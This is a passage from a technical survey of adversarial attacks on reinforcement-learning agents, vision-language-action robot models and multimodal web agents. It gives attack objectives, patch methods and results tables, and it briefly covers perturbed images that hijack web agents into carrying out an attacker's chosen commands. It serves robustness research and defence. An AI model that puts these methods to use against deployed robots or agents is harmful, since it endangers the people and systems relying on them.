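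Aiming at the lowest-valued action worked less well on Atari. Sun, Zheng and colleagues compared it with FGSM on DQN agents in seven games. It did less damage in six of them, although it used ten gradient steps and FGSM used one. The exception was RoadRunner, where it cut the score from 46,278 to 5,765 and FGSM cut it to 17,012. The small budgets, at most 0.001 per pixel, may explain the other results, because a perturbation that small may cause some other action but not the worst one, and a failed attempt may leave the original action in place. The network's Q-values for actions it rarely takes may also be inaccurate.

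### Looking a few steps ahead

An agent's strong preference for one action does not always mean that a wrong action would be dangerous. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the preference rule to an agent in the driving simulator TORCS. The rule selected many steps on straight roads, where the agent earned the most reward and had a strong preference, but where one wrong turn of the wheel did little harm. The car was more vulnerable near a corner.

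Their critical point attack predicts the consequences of an attack before carrying it out. The attacker trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker considers every possible sequence of N forced actions, predicts the state M steps ahead, and compares it with the state the agent would reach without interference:

damage = |T(state after the attack) − T(state without it)|

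T is a measure of danger that the attacker designs for the task. In TORCS it is the car's distance from the centre of the road, and in Pong it depends on the distance between the ball and the paddle. The attacker attacks only if the predicted damage exceeds a threshold, and uses Carlini–Wagner perturbations to force the chosen actions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tried using predicted reward as T, but the predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons.

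A second method, the antagonist attack, replaces the measure of danger with a network that the attacker trains on the negative of the agent's reward. At each step, this network outputs whether to attack and which action to force, with a limit on the number of attacks per episode. The attacker again uses a Carlini–Wagner perturbation to force the action.

These are the numbers of perturbed steps that Sun, Zhang and colleagues found necessary for a successful attack:

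| Task | Preference rule | Critical point | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not reported |

The Atari counts seem to cover one point or life rather than a whole game, because six steps were 9% of the total in Pong, which implies only about 67 steps. Making the agent lose a full game of Pong by 21 points to 0 would then take about 42 perturbations with the critical point attack. In TORCS, one forced turn usually made the car crash or go out of control. The attacker predicted critical moments there with 81.5% accuracy.

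The small counts also depend on a prediction model trained on about 20 million frames. For Atari, the model used the console's memory because images did not directly provide quantities such as the ball's position. Sun, Zhang and colleagues limited the number of perturbed steps but not the size of each perturbation. With a tight limit on size, the attacker might be unable to force the chosen action at the critical moment and would then need more attempts.

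### The attack as a decision problem

An attacker can avoid the mistake in the two-choice example by valuing each action on the assumption that the attack will continue. Zhang and colleagues formalised this in 2020 as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary process a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. For a fixed policy π, the agent's value under the strongest attack satisfies

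V(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|s′) · E[ r + γV(s_next) | s, a ]

Here r and s_next are the reward and next state that result from taking action a in the true state s. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V converges to the correct values.

In the two-choice example, with γ = 1 and an attacker who can force either action, the value of the second choice is −10. At the first choice, the attacker compares 5 for stopping with −10 for continuing, so it lets the agent continue. A per-step attacker who uses the agent's ordinary Q-values compares 5 with 10, so it makes the agent stop.

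The equation has this form because a fixed policy and its environment together make up an ordinary decision process for the attacker. The attacker's action is the false observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. An attacker can therefore use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to look for the strongest attack. (Zhang and colleagues also used the framework to train more resistant policies.)

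*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) begins with an agent on a small grid that had to reach a goal and avoid traps. By shifting the agent's observed position by one square, the attacker could make an agent that normally reached the goal hit a trap repeatedly. The agent was vulnerable because it had learned to rely completely on its observations, and nearby squares sometimes required different actions. The policy was a table with no neural network, so the weakness did not come from the irregular decision boundaries that gradient attacks exploit.

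For larger tasks, the attacker is a neural network that outputs a perturbation, which is then projected back into the budget. Training needs no gradients from the agent's policy, because the attacker treats the agent as part of the environment. In two simulated robot tasks, the learned attacker made the robots move in the wrong direction and collect a large negative reward, whereas an earlier strong attack had stopped them from moving forward.

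This end-to-end approach is hard to apply to images. For a standard Atari observation, the attacker's network has to choose 28,224 numbers at every step and learn from the game's score which combinations harm the agent. In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019), Russo and Proutiere reduced images to a small set of features before training the attacker. Sun, Zheng and colleagues object that designing such features takes expert knowledge, which can be hard to obtain.

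### Splitting the choice of action from the perturbation

Sun, Zheng and colleagues' own method, PA-AD, divides the attacker into a "director" and an "actor". For a policy that always takes its top-ranked action, the director is a trained network that picks an action b for the agent to take. The actor is a gradient calculation that looks for a perturbation to make this happen:

maximise π(b|s′) − max_{a≠b} π(a|s′)
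subject to ‖s′ − s‖∞ ≤ ε

In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting 28,224 pixel values. It learns from the agent's lost reward, so in the two-choice example it could learn to let the agent continue and then force the wrong action.

The actor's objective is the Carlini–Wagner margin with its sign reversed, computed on probabilities instead of raw scores. A fixed budget replaces the penalty on the perturbation's length, and the actor needs no κ because it makes the chosen action's lead as large as the budget allows. Sun, Zheng and colleagues approximated the solution with a single FGSM step. Like the antagonist attack of 2020, PA-AD uses a trained network to choose the action. The antagonist attack limits the number of perturbations and forces the action with Carlini–Wagner, while PA-AD limits the size of each perturbation and can perturb every step.

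If the agent samples its actions, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as possible. The agent's value changes monotonically as its action probabilities at a single state move along a straight line, so if a small shift does harm, a larger one in the same direction does at least as much.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues proved that an ideal director and actor would produce the strongest attack within the budget. The implemented attack may be weaker, because the director may not learn the best strategy and a single FGSM step may miss a perturbation that would force the chosen action.

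### How much planning adds

The comparison on DQN agents used budgets small enough for the per-step attacks to leave room for improvement. These are average scores over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | ε | No attack | FGSM | Nesterov momentum | Lowest Q-value | End-to-end learned | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
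| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

PA-AD produced the lowest score in every game. It reduced the score by more than the best per-step attack in each game, with a margin ranging from almost nothing in Seaquest to 75% in Boxing and a median of about 14%. In Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham, PA-AD reduced the score to its minimum, so its advantage could not have been larger.

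PA-AD also produced the lowest average score in all six games with A2C agents, which use a close relative of A3C. Its lead in Pong was small (−13 versus −11 for the momentum attack), and scores varied by six or seven points between episodes. In Alien, it cut the score from 1,615 to 507, while the momentum attack cut it to 940.

The end-to-end attacker trained on as many frames as PA-AD but usually did little more damage than random noise. This supports splitting the problem, because both attackers learned from the agent's lost reward and differed mainly in the size of the space they chose from.

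The momentum attack, which took ten steps, did slightly better than one-step FGSM in most games. Sun, Zheng and colleagues tried decay factors of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and found only minor differences, so most of the attack's advantage probably comes from taking more steps rather than from accumulating gradients.

The comparison did not include the Carlini–Wagner attack or DeepFool, so it is unclear how much a more accurate perturbation would add. A researcher could test this by keeping a trained director fixed and replacing the actor's FGSM step with a longer search within the same perturbation budget. If the agent's score fell further, the single step must have been failing to force some of the director's choices.

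PA-AD does most of its computation before the attack, when it trains the director. This training took 5 million frames for each DQN agent and 10 million for each A2C agent, whereas FGSM needs no training. During the game, PA-AD needs only one pass through the director and one gradient calculation per step, so it should run nearly as fast as FGSM and far faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The end-to-end attacker is more competitive when observations contain few numbers. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 inputs, it reduced the average return from 7,117 to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD. On Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 inputs, PA-AD was much stronger, reducing the average return to −2,580, compared with −872 for the end-to-end attacker.

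Learned attacks can also fail because of poor training settings. Sun, Zheng and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each method on Walker, a two-legged robot with a clean return of 4,472. About a fifth of the combinations brought the return below 2,000 for PA-AD. Only one did for the end-to-end attacker, and most left the return between 4,000 and 4,500. If a policy withstands one learned attacker, that attacker may have been badly trained, so a fair test of robustness has to include a search over the attacker's settings.

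## Continuous actions and vision-language-action models

An Atari agent picks one action from a short list, whereas a robot controller usually outputs a vector of numbers, such as a torque for each joint. A small change in the observation shifts those numbers slightly. The controller does not score a list of alternatives, so there is no boundary where two actions score equally. DeepFool therefore has no boundary to step towards, and the margin loss in the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks has no second action to compare with the first.

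An attacker can define a boundary by hand. If a torque is a = 4x and the attacker counts any change of at least 0.2 as a success, the smallest successful perturbation is 0.2/4 = 0.05. This is DeepFool's formula with a chosen threshold in place of the gap between two Q-values. But the policy doesn't determine which threshold matters, so researchers usually fix the perturbation budget and look for the most harmful perturbation within it. The attacker needs a new loss, but momentum works unchanged because it affects only how gradients are combined.

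### Three replacements for the margin loss

Let s be the clean observation, s′ the perturbed one and π(s) the action the policy outputs. For a policy that samples its actions, π(s) is the mean of the distribution. With s′ kept within the budget, the attacker can push the output towards a chosen action b:

minimise ‖π(s′) − b‖₂²

The attacker can instead change the distribution of actions as much as possible:

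maximise (π(s′) − π(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s′) − π(s))

Or the attacker can lower the value of the action the agent takes, as estimated by a critic, a network that predicts the return from an observation and an action:

minimise Q(s, π(s′))

Zhang and colleagues introduced the second objective in 2020 as the maximal action difference attack. PPO controllers often draw actions from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. If Σ is the same for every observation, the expression equals twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The expression gives more weight to joints whose torques the policy varies little. For deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose policies choose actions without randomness, Σ is the identity matrix and the expression is the squared distance between the two actions.

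In the third objective, the critic receives the clean observation because the true state has not changed. Pattanaik and colleagues had given the critic the perturbed observation as well. Zhang and colleagues found that correcting this made the attack more successful.

Maximizing the change in action and minimizing the critic's value can require different perturbations. Suppose a controller outputs two torques, a₁ = 4x and a₂ = y, the clean observation is (x, y) = (0, 0), and the critic is Q = 10 − a₁² − 25a₂². With a Euclidean budget of 0.1, an attack that maximizes the action change moves x, which shifts the first torque by 0.4 and lowers the value by 0.16. An attack that minimizes the critic's value moves y, which shifts the second torque by only 0.1 but lowers the value by 0.25.

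Both objectives have zero gradient at the clean observation in this example, because the action difference starts at its minimum and the policy already outputs the action with the highest critic value. The gradient therefore provides no direction for a single FGSM step. For the action difference, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search off the starting point. A real policy rarely outputs the exact action that maximizes its critic's value, so the critic gradient is usually small rather than zero.

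### Results on simulated robots

The critic attack depends on a good estimate of Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s, but PPO's critic learns only V(s), the value of the situation itself. Minimising V(s′) finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, but that observation may not make the agent act badly.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their own critic by watching the fixed policy act. Their "robust Sarsa" method minimises the sum, over recorded steps, of

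[r + γQ(s₊, a₊) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

Here s₊ and a₊ are the next state and action. The first term fits the critic to the observed rewards. The second penalises sharp changes in value when the action changes slightly, because they make the critic's gradients misleading.

They tested the attacks on PPO policies for three walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The budget limits the change to each normalised input, and the returns are averages over 50 episodes:

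| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic (V) | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

On Walker2d, the action difference attack did no more harm than random noise, while the robust Sarsa attack reduced the return by 80%. An attacker who only tries to change the action as much as possible can miss the changes that make the robot fall.

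DDPG policies were vulnerable too. Under the strongest attack tested, the return of the median policy from 11 training runs fell from 3,302 to 606 on Hopper at ε = 0.075, and from 1,487 to 142 on Ant at ε = 0.2. On Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, the return fell from −4.37 to −27.87, but with a much larger ε of 1.5. If normalisation divides each input by its standard deviation, as is usual, that ε exceeds the input's typical variation, so the perturbation is not small.

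### Newer attacks on robot controllers

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* compares three ways of choosing a perturbation's direction on HalfCheetah, the running robot with 17 inputs. The controller uses soft actor-critic, a method that trains a policy and a critic together. Each attack takes one step of Euclidean length η:

- Random noise picks any direction.
- The target-action attack follows the gradient that moves the output towards a random action within 0.00005 of the current one in each coordinate.
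- The critic attack follows the gradient that lowers Q(s, π(s′)).

The target in the second attack is so close that a step of ordinary length normally moves the action well past it. In effect, the target sets a random direction in which to push the action, and the gradient gives an efficient way to push it.

The paper's main contribution is a rule for choosing η at each step. A perturbation that an agent can easily recover from on open ground may be fatal on a narrow bridge. A trained network predicts the return for 40 candidate lengths, and the attacker uses the largest one whose predicted return is at least

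(1 − α) · (return at the maximum length) + α · (return without an attack)

Lower values of α produced longer perturbations and lower returns. The rule is meant for training, where the task should stay hard but solvable, so an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible has no reason to follow it. The maximum length in the calibration tests was 0.3, or about 0.073 per input if spread evenly. This is close to the per-input limit in the Hopper tests if the inputs have similar scales.

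Measuring only return can also miss safety violations. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, studied controllers trained to earn reward while limiting a safety cost, such as the number of steps spent speeding. They found that an attacker with recordings of safe behaviour and a matching practice environment could cause violations without access to the controller's network. In a driving simulator, the average cost per episode rose from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. On a simulated drone task, raising the attack budget from 0.05 to 0.20 increased the cost from 8.68 to 256.14 but also increased the return from 829 to 964, so the more dangerous attack would seem milder if judged by return alone.

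The attack beat random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. Recordings of a different controller doing the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target. The attack drove a small physical robot off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, while random perturbations did so in none of five. However, Fan and colleagues perturbed the 130 numbers that the robot's software passed to the controller, mostly a compressed version of the camera image. An attacker would therefore need access to that software, and the result does not show that altering the camera image would work.

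### Models that output actions as tokens

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot actions. OpenVLA, an open model used in many attack studies, outputs actions the way a language model outputs words. It divides the range of each movement and rotation into 256 bins and produces a token for the chosen bin. Every bin has a logit, so the margin loss, cross-entropy and DeepFool all apply again.

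Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that neighbouring action bins differ by only about 0.007, so moving the output to the next bin barely affects the robot. An attack that stops at the nearest decision boundary, such as DeepFool or the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0, may therefore change the token with almost no effect on the robot's movement.

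Their own untargeted objective uses the distance between bins. Let p_b be the probability of bin b. The attacker computes an average action and pulls it towards whichever end of the range is farther from the correct action:

average action = Σ_b p_b · b/256
minimise (average action − farther end of the range)²

If the correct action is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker pulls the probability-weighted average of the action bins towards 1. The average can move without changing what the robot does, because the model outputs its most likely bin. With a probability of 0.6 on 0.3 and 0.4 on 1, the average is 0.58, but the model still outputs 0.3. The attacker has to push until a distant bin becomes the most likely one.

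### Small pixel changes to camera images

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, attacked OpenVLA without using its action logits. Their attacker has the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into features, but not the language model behind it. The attacker changes the image to make its features as different as possible from the clean ones, measured by the angle between them:

maximise 1 − cos( F(s′), F(s) )
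subject to ‖s′ − s‖∞ ≤ ε

They used sign-gradient steps of 1/255 and computed a new perturbation for every camera image. The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks in which a robot arm moves objects:

| Budget | Gradient steps | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 23.5% |
| 4/255, random noise | – | 25.2% |
| 2/255 | 2 | 39.2% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 90.7% |
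| 4/255 | 5 | 99.8% |
| 4/255 | 6 | 100% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 100% |

The number of steps rose with the budget, which exaggerates the apparent threshold between 2/255 and 4/255. Two more steps at 4/255 raised the rate from 90.7% to 100%, so extra steps might also have helped at 2/255.

Restricting the changes to the tenth of the image with the most encoder attention made almost no difference, with a failure rate of 91.4% after four steps and 100% after six. The elastic-net attack also favours sparse changes, but it selects the pixels during its search rather than in advance from an attention map.

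Each gradient step took about 0.06 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. Six steps would delay each image by about 0.36 seconds, limiting a live attack to fewer than three images per second.

A small change can also make a robot stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, used cross-entropy to make a model output the token that means "do nothing" or ends its sequence of actions. The attacker does not know which instruction the user will give, so the loss covers 20 possible instructions at once. The full method also swaps words for synonyms to find instructions under which the model is hardest to freeze. These are the shares of images that froze each model at ε = 4/255:

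| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| One instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| 20 instructions, randomly sampled | 49.0% | 92.0% | 25.4% |
| 20 instructions, written by a language model | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| The same, with synonym search | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

Most of the gain came from using many instructions, and the synonym search added 2 to 11 percentage points. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the budget on SpatialVLA, and at 1/255 the attack almost never froze the model. These rates count frozen images rather than failed tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the ADVLA results.

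### Visible patches

A patch replaces part of the image, with no limit on how much each pixel there changes. The attacker usually computes one patch in advance and reuses it for every frame. A printed patch is an object in the scene, so it physically alters the environment, but it misleads the robot only through the camera.

Wang, Han and colleagues computed patches on an OpenVLA model trained for one set of LIBERO tasks and tested them on models for all four sets. The average failure rate was 23.5% without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. Patches computed with their objective, applied to the three directions of movement, raised it to 100%, but patches computed with ordinary cross-entropy raised it to 99.5%.

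The choice of objective mattered more when the patch came from a less similar model. With a patch computed on the general OpenVLA model and real-robot images, cross-entropy made the LIBERO models fail on 56% of the tasks with different objects and 80% of those with different goals. The distance-based objective reached 100% on both. Because it aims for a large movement error, its patches may be more likely to ruin the task even when their effect is weaker on a second model.

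This objective did less well in later transfer tests. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) tests patches from OpenVLA on 12 models from three families. The distance-based attack was the strongest earlier method, but it caused an average failure rate of only 37.5%. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) introduces an objective designed for transfer. On a fine-tuned relative of OpenVLA, it cut task success from 98.25% to 5.75%, while earlier objectives left success between 41% and 69%.

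Part of a patch's effect can come from covering or cluttering the image. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a harmless patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. An optimised patch made every task fail when the attacker had full access to the model and 86% of tasks fail without that access.

Patches also work on physical robots. Wang, Han and colleagues report a success rate above 43% over 100 trials with a real arm, far below their simulated result. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports stronger effects from an 18-centimetre printed square, which reduced OpenVLA's success on two tasks from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8%. That patch was on a rigid support facing the overhead camera, which favours the attacker.

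### Models that generate continuous actions

Other VLA models, including π0 and its successor π0.5, generate a short sequence of continuous actions by flow matching. The model starts with random numbers A⁰ and repeatedly moves them towards a usable action sequence:

A^(τ + 1/K) = A^τ + (1/K) · v(A^τ, s)

Here v is the velocity, a direction of movement that the network computes from the current numbers, the camera images and the instruction. The time τ runs from 0 to 1 in K steps, usually ten. This process produces no action logits, so *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) leaves π0 out of its tests of the token-based attacks. We can learn little about this mechanism from the freezing result for π0, because that attack targeted an end-of-sequence token.

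*RobustVLA* (2025) compares π0 with π0-FAST, a version that has the same pretrained backbone but outputs tokens. The continuous version withstood perturbations better, and its advantage grew as the perturbations became more severe. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that this robustness is largely an illusion, because earlier attacks ignored the way the model generates its actions. They computed a patch that changes the velocity as much as possible at the first step:

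maximise ‖ v(A⁰, s′) − v(A⁰, s) ‖₂²

This resembles the maximal action difference objective, applied to the start of the calculation instead of its result. An error at the first step affects every later one. The patch covered about 2% of the wrist camera's image for π0 and had twice the width and height for π0.5. Without a patch, the models completed 95.0% and 97.3% of tasks. The table gives the relative drop in success that each patch caused:

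| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Distance-based objective on the final action | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Disrupted image features | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| First-step velocity (DRIFT) | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The third row uses the method from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), with the larger patch on both models.

Results for π0.5 varied widely around the 30.5% average. On one set of tasks, the older, distance-based objective caused an average drop of 34.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. Those figures are consistent with one run that made every task fail and two that had almost no effect. The objective can apparently produce a patch that defeats a flow-matching model, but the search often fails to find one.

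Attacking more steps made DRIFT weaker. When the objective included the first three steps, the average drop on π0 shrank from 99.8% to 77.5%. Tae and Lee found that the gradients from early and late steps partly oppose each other, so adding them cancels some of the signal.

The patched robot usually failed by closing its gripper too early. In five recorded episodes with π0, it did so within the first seven control steps, long before reaching the object, whereas the unpatched robot waited until about step 46. The average action error was only 8.5% of its maximum, about twice that of the distance-based attack. As on Walker2d, the size of the action change was a poor predictor of the damage.

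DRIFT does not settle whether continuous output is more robust. Tae and Lee showed that continuous models can be broken, but they did not attack π0-FAST, so they could not compare how easily continuous and token models break. Their patches also needed large pixel changes. When each pixel could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack had little effect on π0, while a limit of 0.1 allowed it to cause a 97% drop. The ADVLA attack on OpenVLA used changes of only 0.016, but across the whole image. Running the DRIFT objective across the whole image with the same limit as ADVLA would give a fairer comparison.

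Even closely related flow-matching models did not have the same weak points. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the larger patch lowered success by 8.9% when computed on π0 and tested on π0.5, and by 24.7% when computed on π0.5 and tested on π0. An attacker without access to the target would need a different method. Placing an object in the scene may be one option against a robot with several cameras. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that an adversarial object visible to only one camera still lowered task success by 14.3% to 18.6%.

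### Web agents

A multimodal web agent reads images of a web page and writes commands for a browser. Its output is text, so an attacker can use cross-entropy to make a particular command more likely. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tests whether perturbed images transfer between the vision-language models that control such agents. The attack made the agent carry out the attacker's choice 81.2% to 93.5% of the time between versions of the same model, including upgrades and fine-tuned variants, and 4.5% to 23.8% of the time across different architectures.

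The attacker's goal partly explains the low success rates across architectures. A robot patch succeeds if it causes any serious error, while the web attack has to make the agent select one particular option. The perturbed images still shifted the probabilities of different commands on unrelated models, but rarely by enough to control what the agent did.

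## How the attacks compare in lost reward and changed actions

The choice of norm can change which of two attacks looks stronger. On the toy policy, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation (−0.06, 0) and the FGSM perturbation (−0.06, 0.06) both bring actions A and C to a tie. Both change any input by at most 0.06, so the attacks are equally strong by the L∞ norm. By Euclidean length, the FGSM perturbation is 41% longer. Stretching the Carlini–Wagner perturbation to that length puts C ahead of A by 0.12.

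A fair comparison uses the same norm and perturbation size for every attack. The attacks should also take a similar number of gradient steps, because ten steps usually do more damage than one, whatever else differs. If an attack has a confidence setting, the Q-values need a common scale. Scores vary between episodes, so a handful of games may not be enough to rank two attacks. The comparison should also include a random perturbation of the same size, to show how much of the damage comes from the direction of the attack's perturbation. Few experiments on policies meet all these conditions.

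### Impact

Games keep score in different ways, so Korkmaz converts each drop in score to a common scale:

impact = (clean score − score under attack) / (clean score − worst-action score)

The worst-action score is what the agent gets by taking the worst possible action in every state. If a Pong agent wins 21–0 without an attack and loses 21–0 at worst, an attack that leads to a draw has an impact of 0.5.

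The measure doesn't distinguish between two attacks that both have an impact of about 1. Impact can also exceed 1, because the worst action at each step doesn't always give the lowest total reward. In the earlier two-choice example, forcing the worse action at every step lowers the score from 10 to 5, but waiting until the second choice to attack lowers it to −10, an impact of 4.

### One direction, three tests

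The main comparison of Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks on policies comes from Korkmaz's shared-features paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022. Korkmaz trained Double DQN agents on six Atari games, computed a perturbation v with each attack, and rescaled it to a fixed Euclidean length L before adding it to an observation s′:

s* = s′ + L · v / ‖v‖₂

L was small enough that Gaussian noise of the same length had little effect on the score. The tests differ in where v comes from:

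- **Fresh:** the attacker computes a new v in every state and uses it only there.
- **Reused:** the attacker computes v in one random state and adds it to every observation of another episode.
- **Other game:** the attacker computes v in a state from a different game.

The last two tests look for high-sensitivity directions. Korkmaz defines a direction v as high-sensitivity if a small shift along it cuts the expected return sharply while a random shift of equal length leaves the return about the same. The definition uses return rather than changed actions because a changed action may do no harm.

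These are the average impacts over ten episodes:

| Test and attack | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, elastic net | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| Fresh, Carlini–Wagner | 0.694 | 0.876 | 0.038 | 0.646 | 0.334 | 1.000 |
| Reused, elastic net | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
| Reused, Carlini–Wagner | 0.118 | 0.649 | 0.019 | 0.956 | 0.228 | 1.000 |
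| Other game, elastic net | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
| Other game, Carlini–Wagner | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.966 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

With fresh directions, Carlini–Wagner and elastic net have similar impact. Carlini–Wagner has the higher impact in BankHeist, RoadRunner and Pong, and elastic net does in the other three games, but only the TimePilot gap is well outside the standard errors. Without TimePilot, the average impact is 0.66 for elastic net and 0.65 for Carlini–Wagner.

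Elastic-net directions have more impact on average than Carlini–Wagner directions when they are reused. In BankHeist, one elastic-net direction reused for a whole episode has an impact of 0.764, compared with 0.118 for one Carlini–Wagner direction, which is within the margin of error of Gaussian noise. Averaged over the six games, the impact is 0.81 for elastic net and 0.50 for Carlini–Wagner. When the directions come from another game, the averages are 0.75 and 0.38, although Carlini–Wagner has more impact in RoadRunner and marginally more in Pong.

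The paper does not report how many starting states Korkmaz sampled, so it is unclear how far to trust these gaps. The standard errors describe variation over ten episodes. If each reused direction came from a single state, the BankHeist result compares one elastic-net perturbation with one Carlini–Wagner perturbation, and a different state might have reversed the result. Sampling 50 starting states per game would remove this doubt.

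Sparsity is the obvious possible cause. At equal Euclidean length, a perturbation spread over a hundredth as many pixels changes each of them ten times as much, and a few large changes may keep their effect better than many small ones as the rest of the screen changes. But the elastic-net penalty that Korkmaz later listed for Atari is so small that the optimiser or learning rate could matter more.

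The Gaussian control cannot settle this because it changes every pixel. A better control for a sparse perturbation would be a shuffled copy, with the same values assigned to random pixels. Shuffling would preserve the perturbation's size in every norm but remove its spatial pattern.

### Why one fixed direction can do more harm than many fresh ones

With the elastic-net attack, computing a new perturbation direction for every state did less damage than reusing a single fixed one in five of the six games, though in Pong the difference was only 0.005. The difference was largest in JamesBond, where the impact was 0.098 for new directions and 0.612 for the fixed one. This is unexpected, because an attacker who computes a new perturbation for every state has more information than one who reuses an old one.

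Korkmaz explains this by looking at which actions the perturbation caused the agent to take. At every step of an attacked episode, Korkmaz recorded the action the agent took and the action it would have taken on the clean observation. The table gives the share of all changed actions that went to a single action (or, in RoadRunner, to the two actions that move the player left). The last column gives the share expected if the changed actions were spread evenly over the alternatives, assuming each game's standard set of actions.

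| Game | Action | Share of changed actions | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 1 | 70.8% | 13% |
| BankHeist | 16 | 38.0% | 6% |
| JamesBond | 12 | 34.5% | 6% |
| RoadRunner | 4 and 12 | 27.9% | 12% |
| TimePilot | 1 | 18.5% | 11% |

In JamesBond, the player has to jump over obstacles, and repeating action 12 keeps the jumps too short. A new perturbation direction in each state causes different wrong actions, and the agent recovers. In CrazyClimber, the fixed direction leaves the agent stuck where almost any other action would free it.

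Random errors add up more slowly than errors in the same direction because they partly cancel. If an attacker pushes a character one square left or right at random 100 times, the character typically ends about 10 squares off course, compared with 100 squares if every push is to the left.

The explanation also fits TimePilot, where the changed actions were the least concentrated and the fixed direction did less harm than fresh ones. But it is less complete than Korkmaz's wording suggests. In JamesBond, almost two-thirds of the changed actions were actions other than 12, although Korkmaz writes that the direction consistently shifts all actions towards action 12.

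The perturbation also led the agent into different situations in Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, since the actions it would have chosen on clean observations during the attack were distributed differently from those in a normal game. In the other three games, that distribution hardly changed.

Korkmaz gives these statistics only for the elastic-net attack. Measuring them for a reused Carlini–Wagner direction would take almost no extra work. If that direction scattered the agent's actions more evenly, that would help explain its weakness in BankHeist and JamesBond.

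### Changing every action is not enough

*PGN* (2023), which introduces a network that generates perturbations and is unrelated to the image attack of the same name, reports both changed actions and scores for three standard attacks:

| Game | Clean score | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 100% changed, −17.5 | 99.7% changed, −21 | 93.4% changed, −21 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,155 | 100% changed, 982 | 99.98% changed, 519 | 100% changed, 222 |
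| Space Invaders | 719 | 89% changed, 465.5 | 98.9% changed, 258.5 | 100% changed, 179 |
| Q*bert | 5,460 | 99.9% changed, 520 | 97.9% changed, 225 | 100% changed, 35 |

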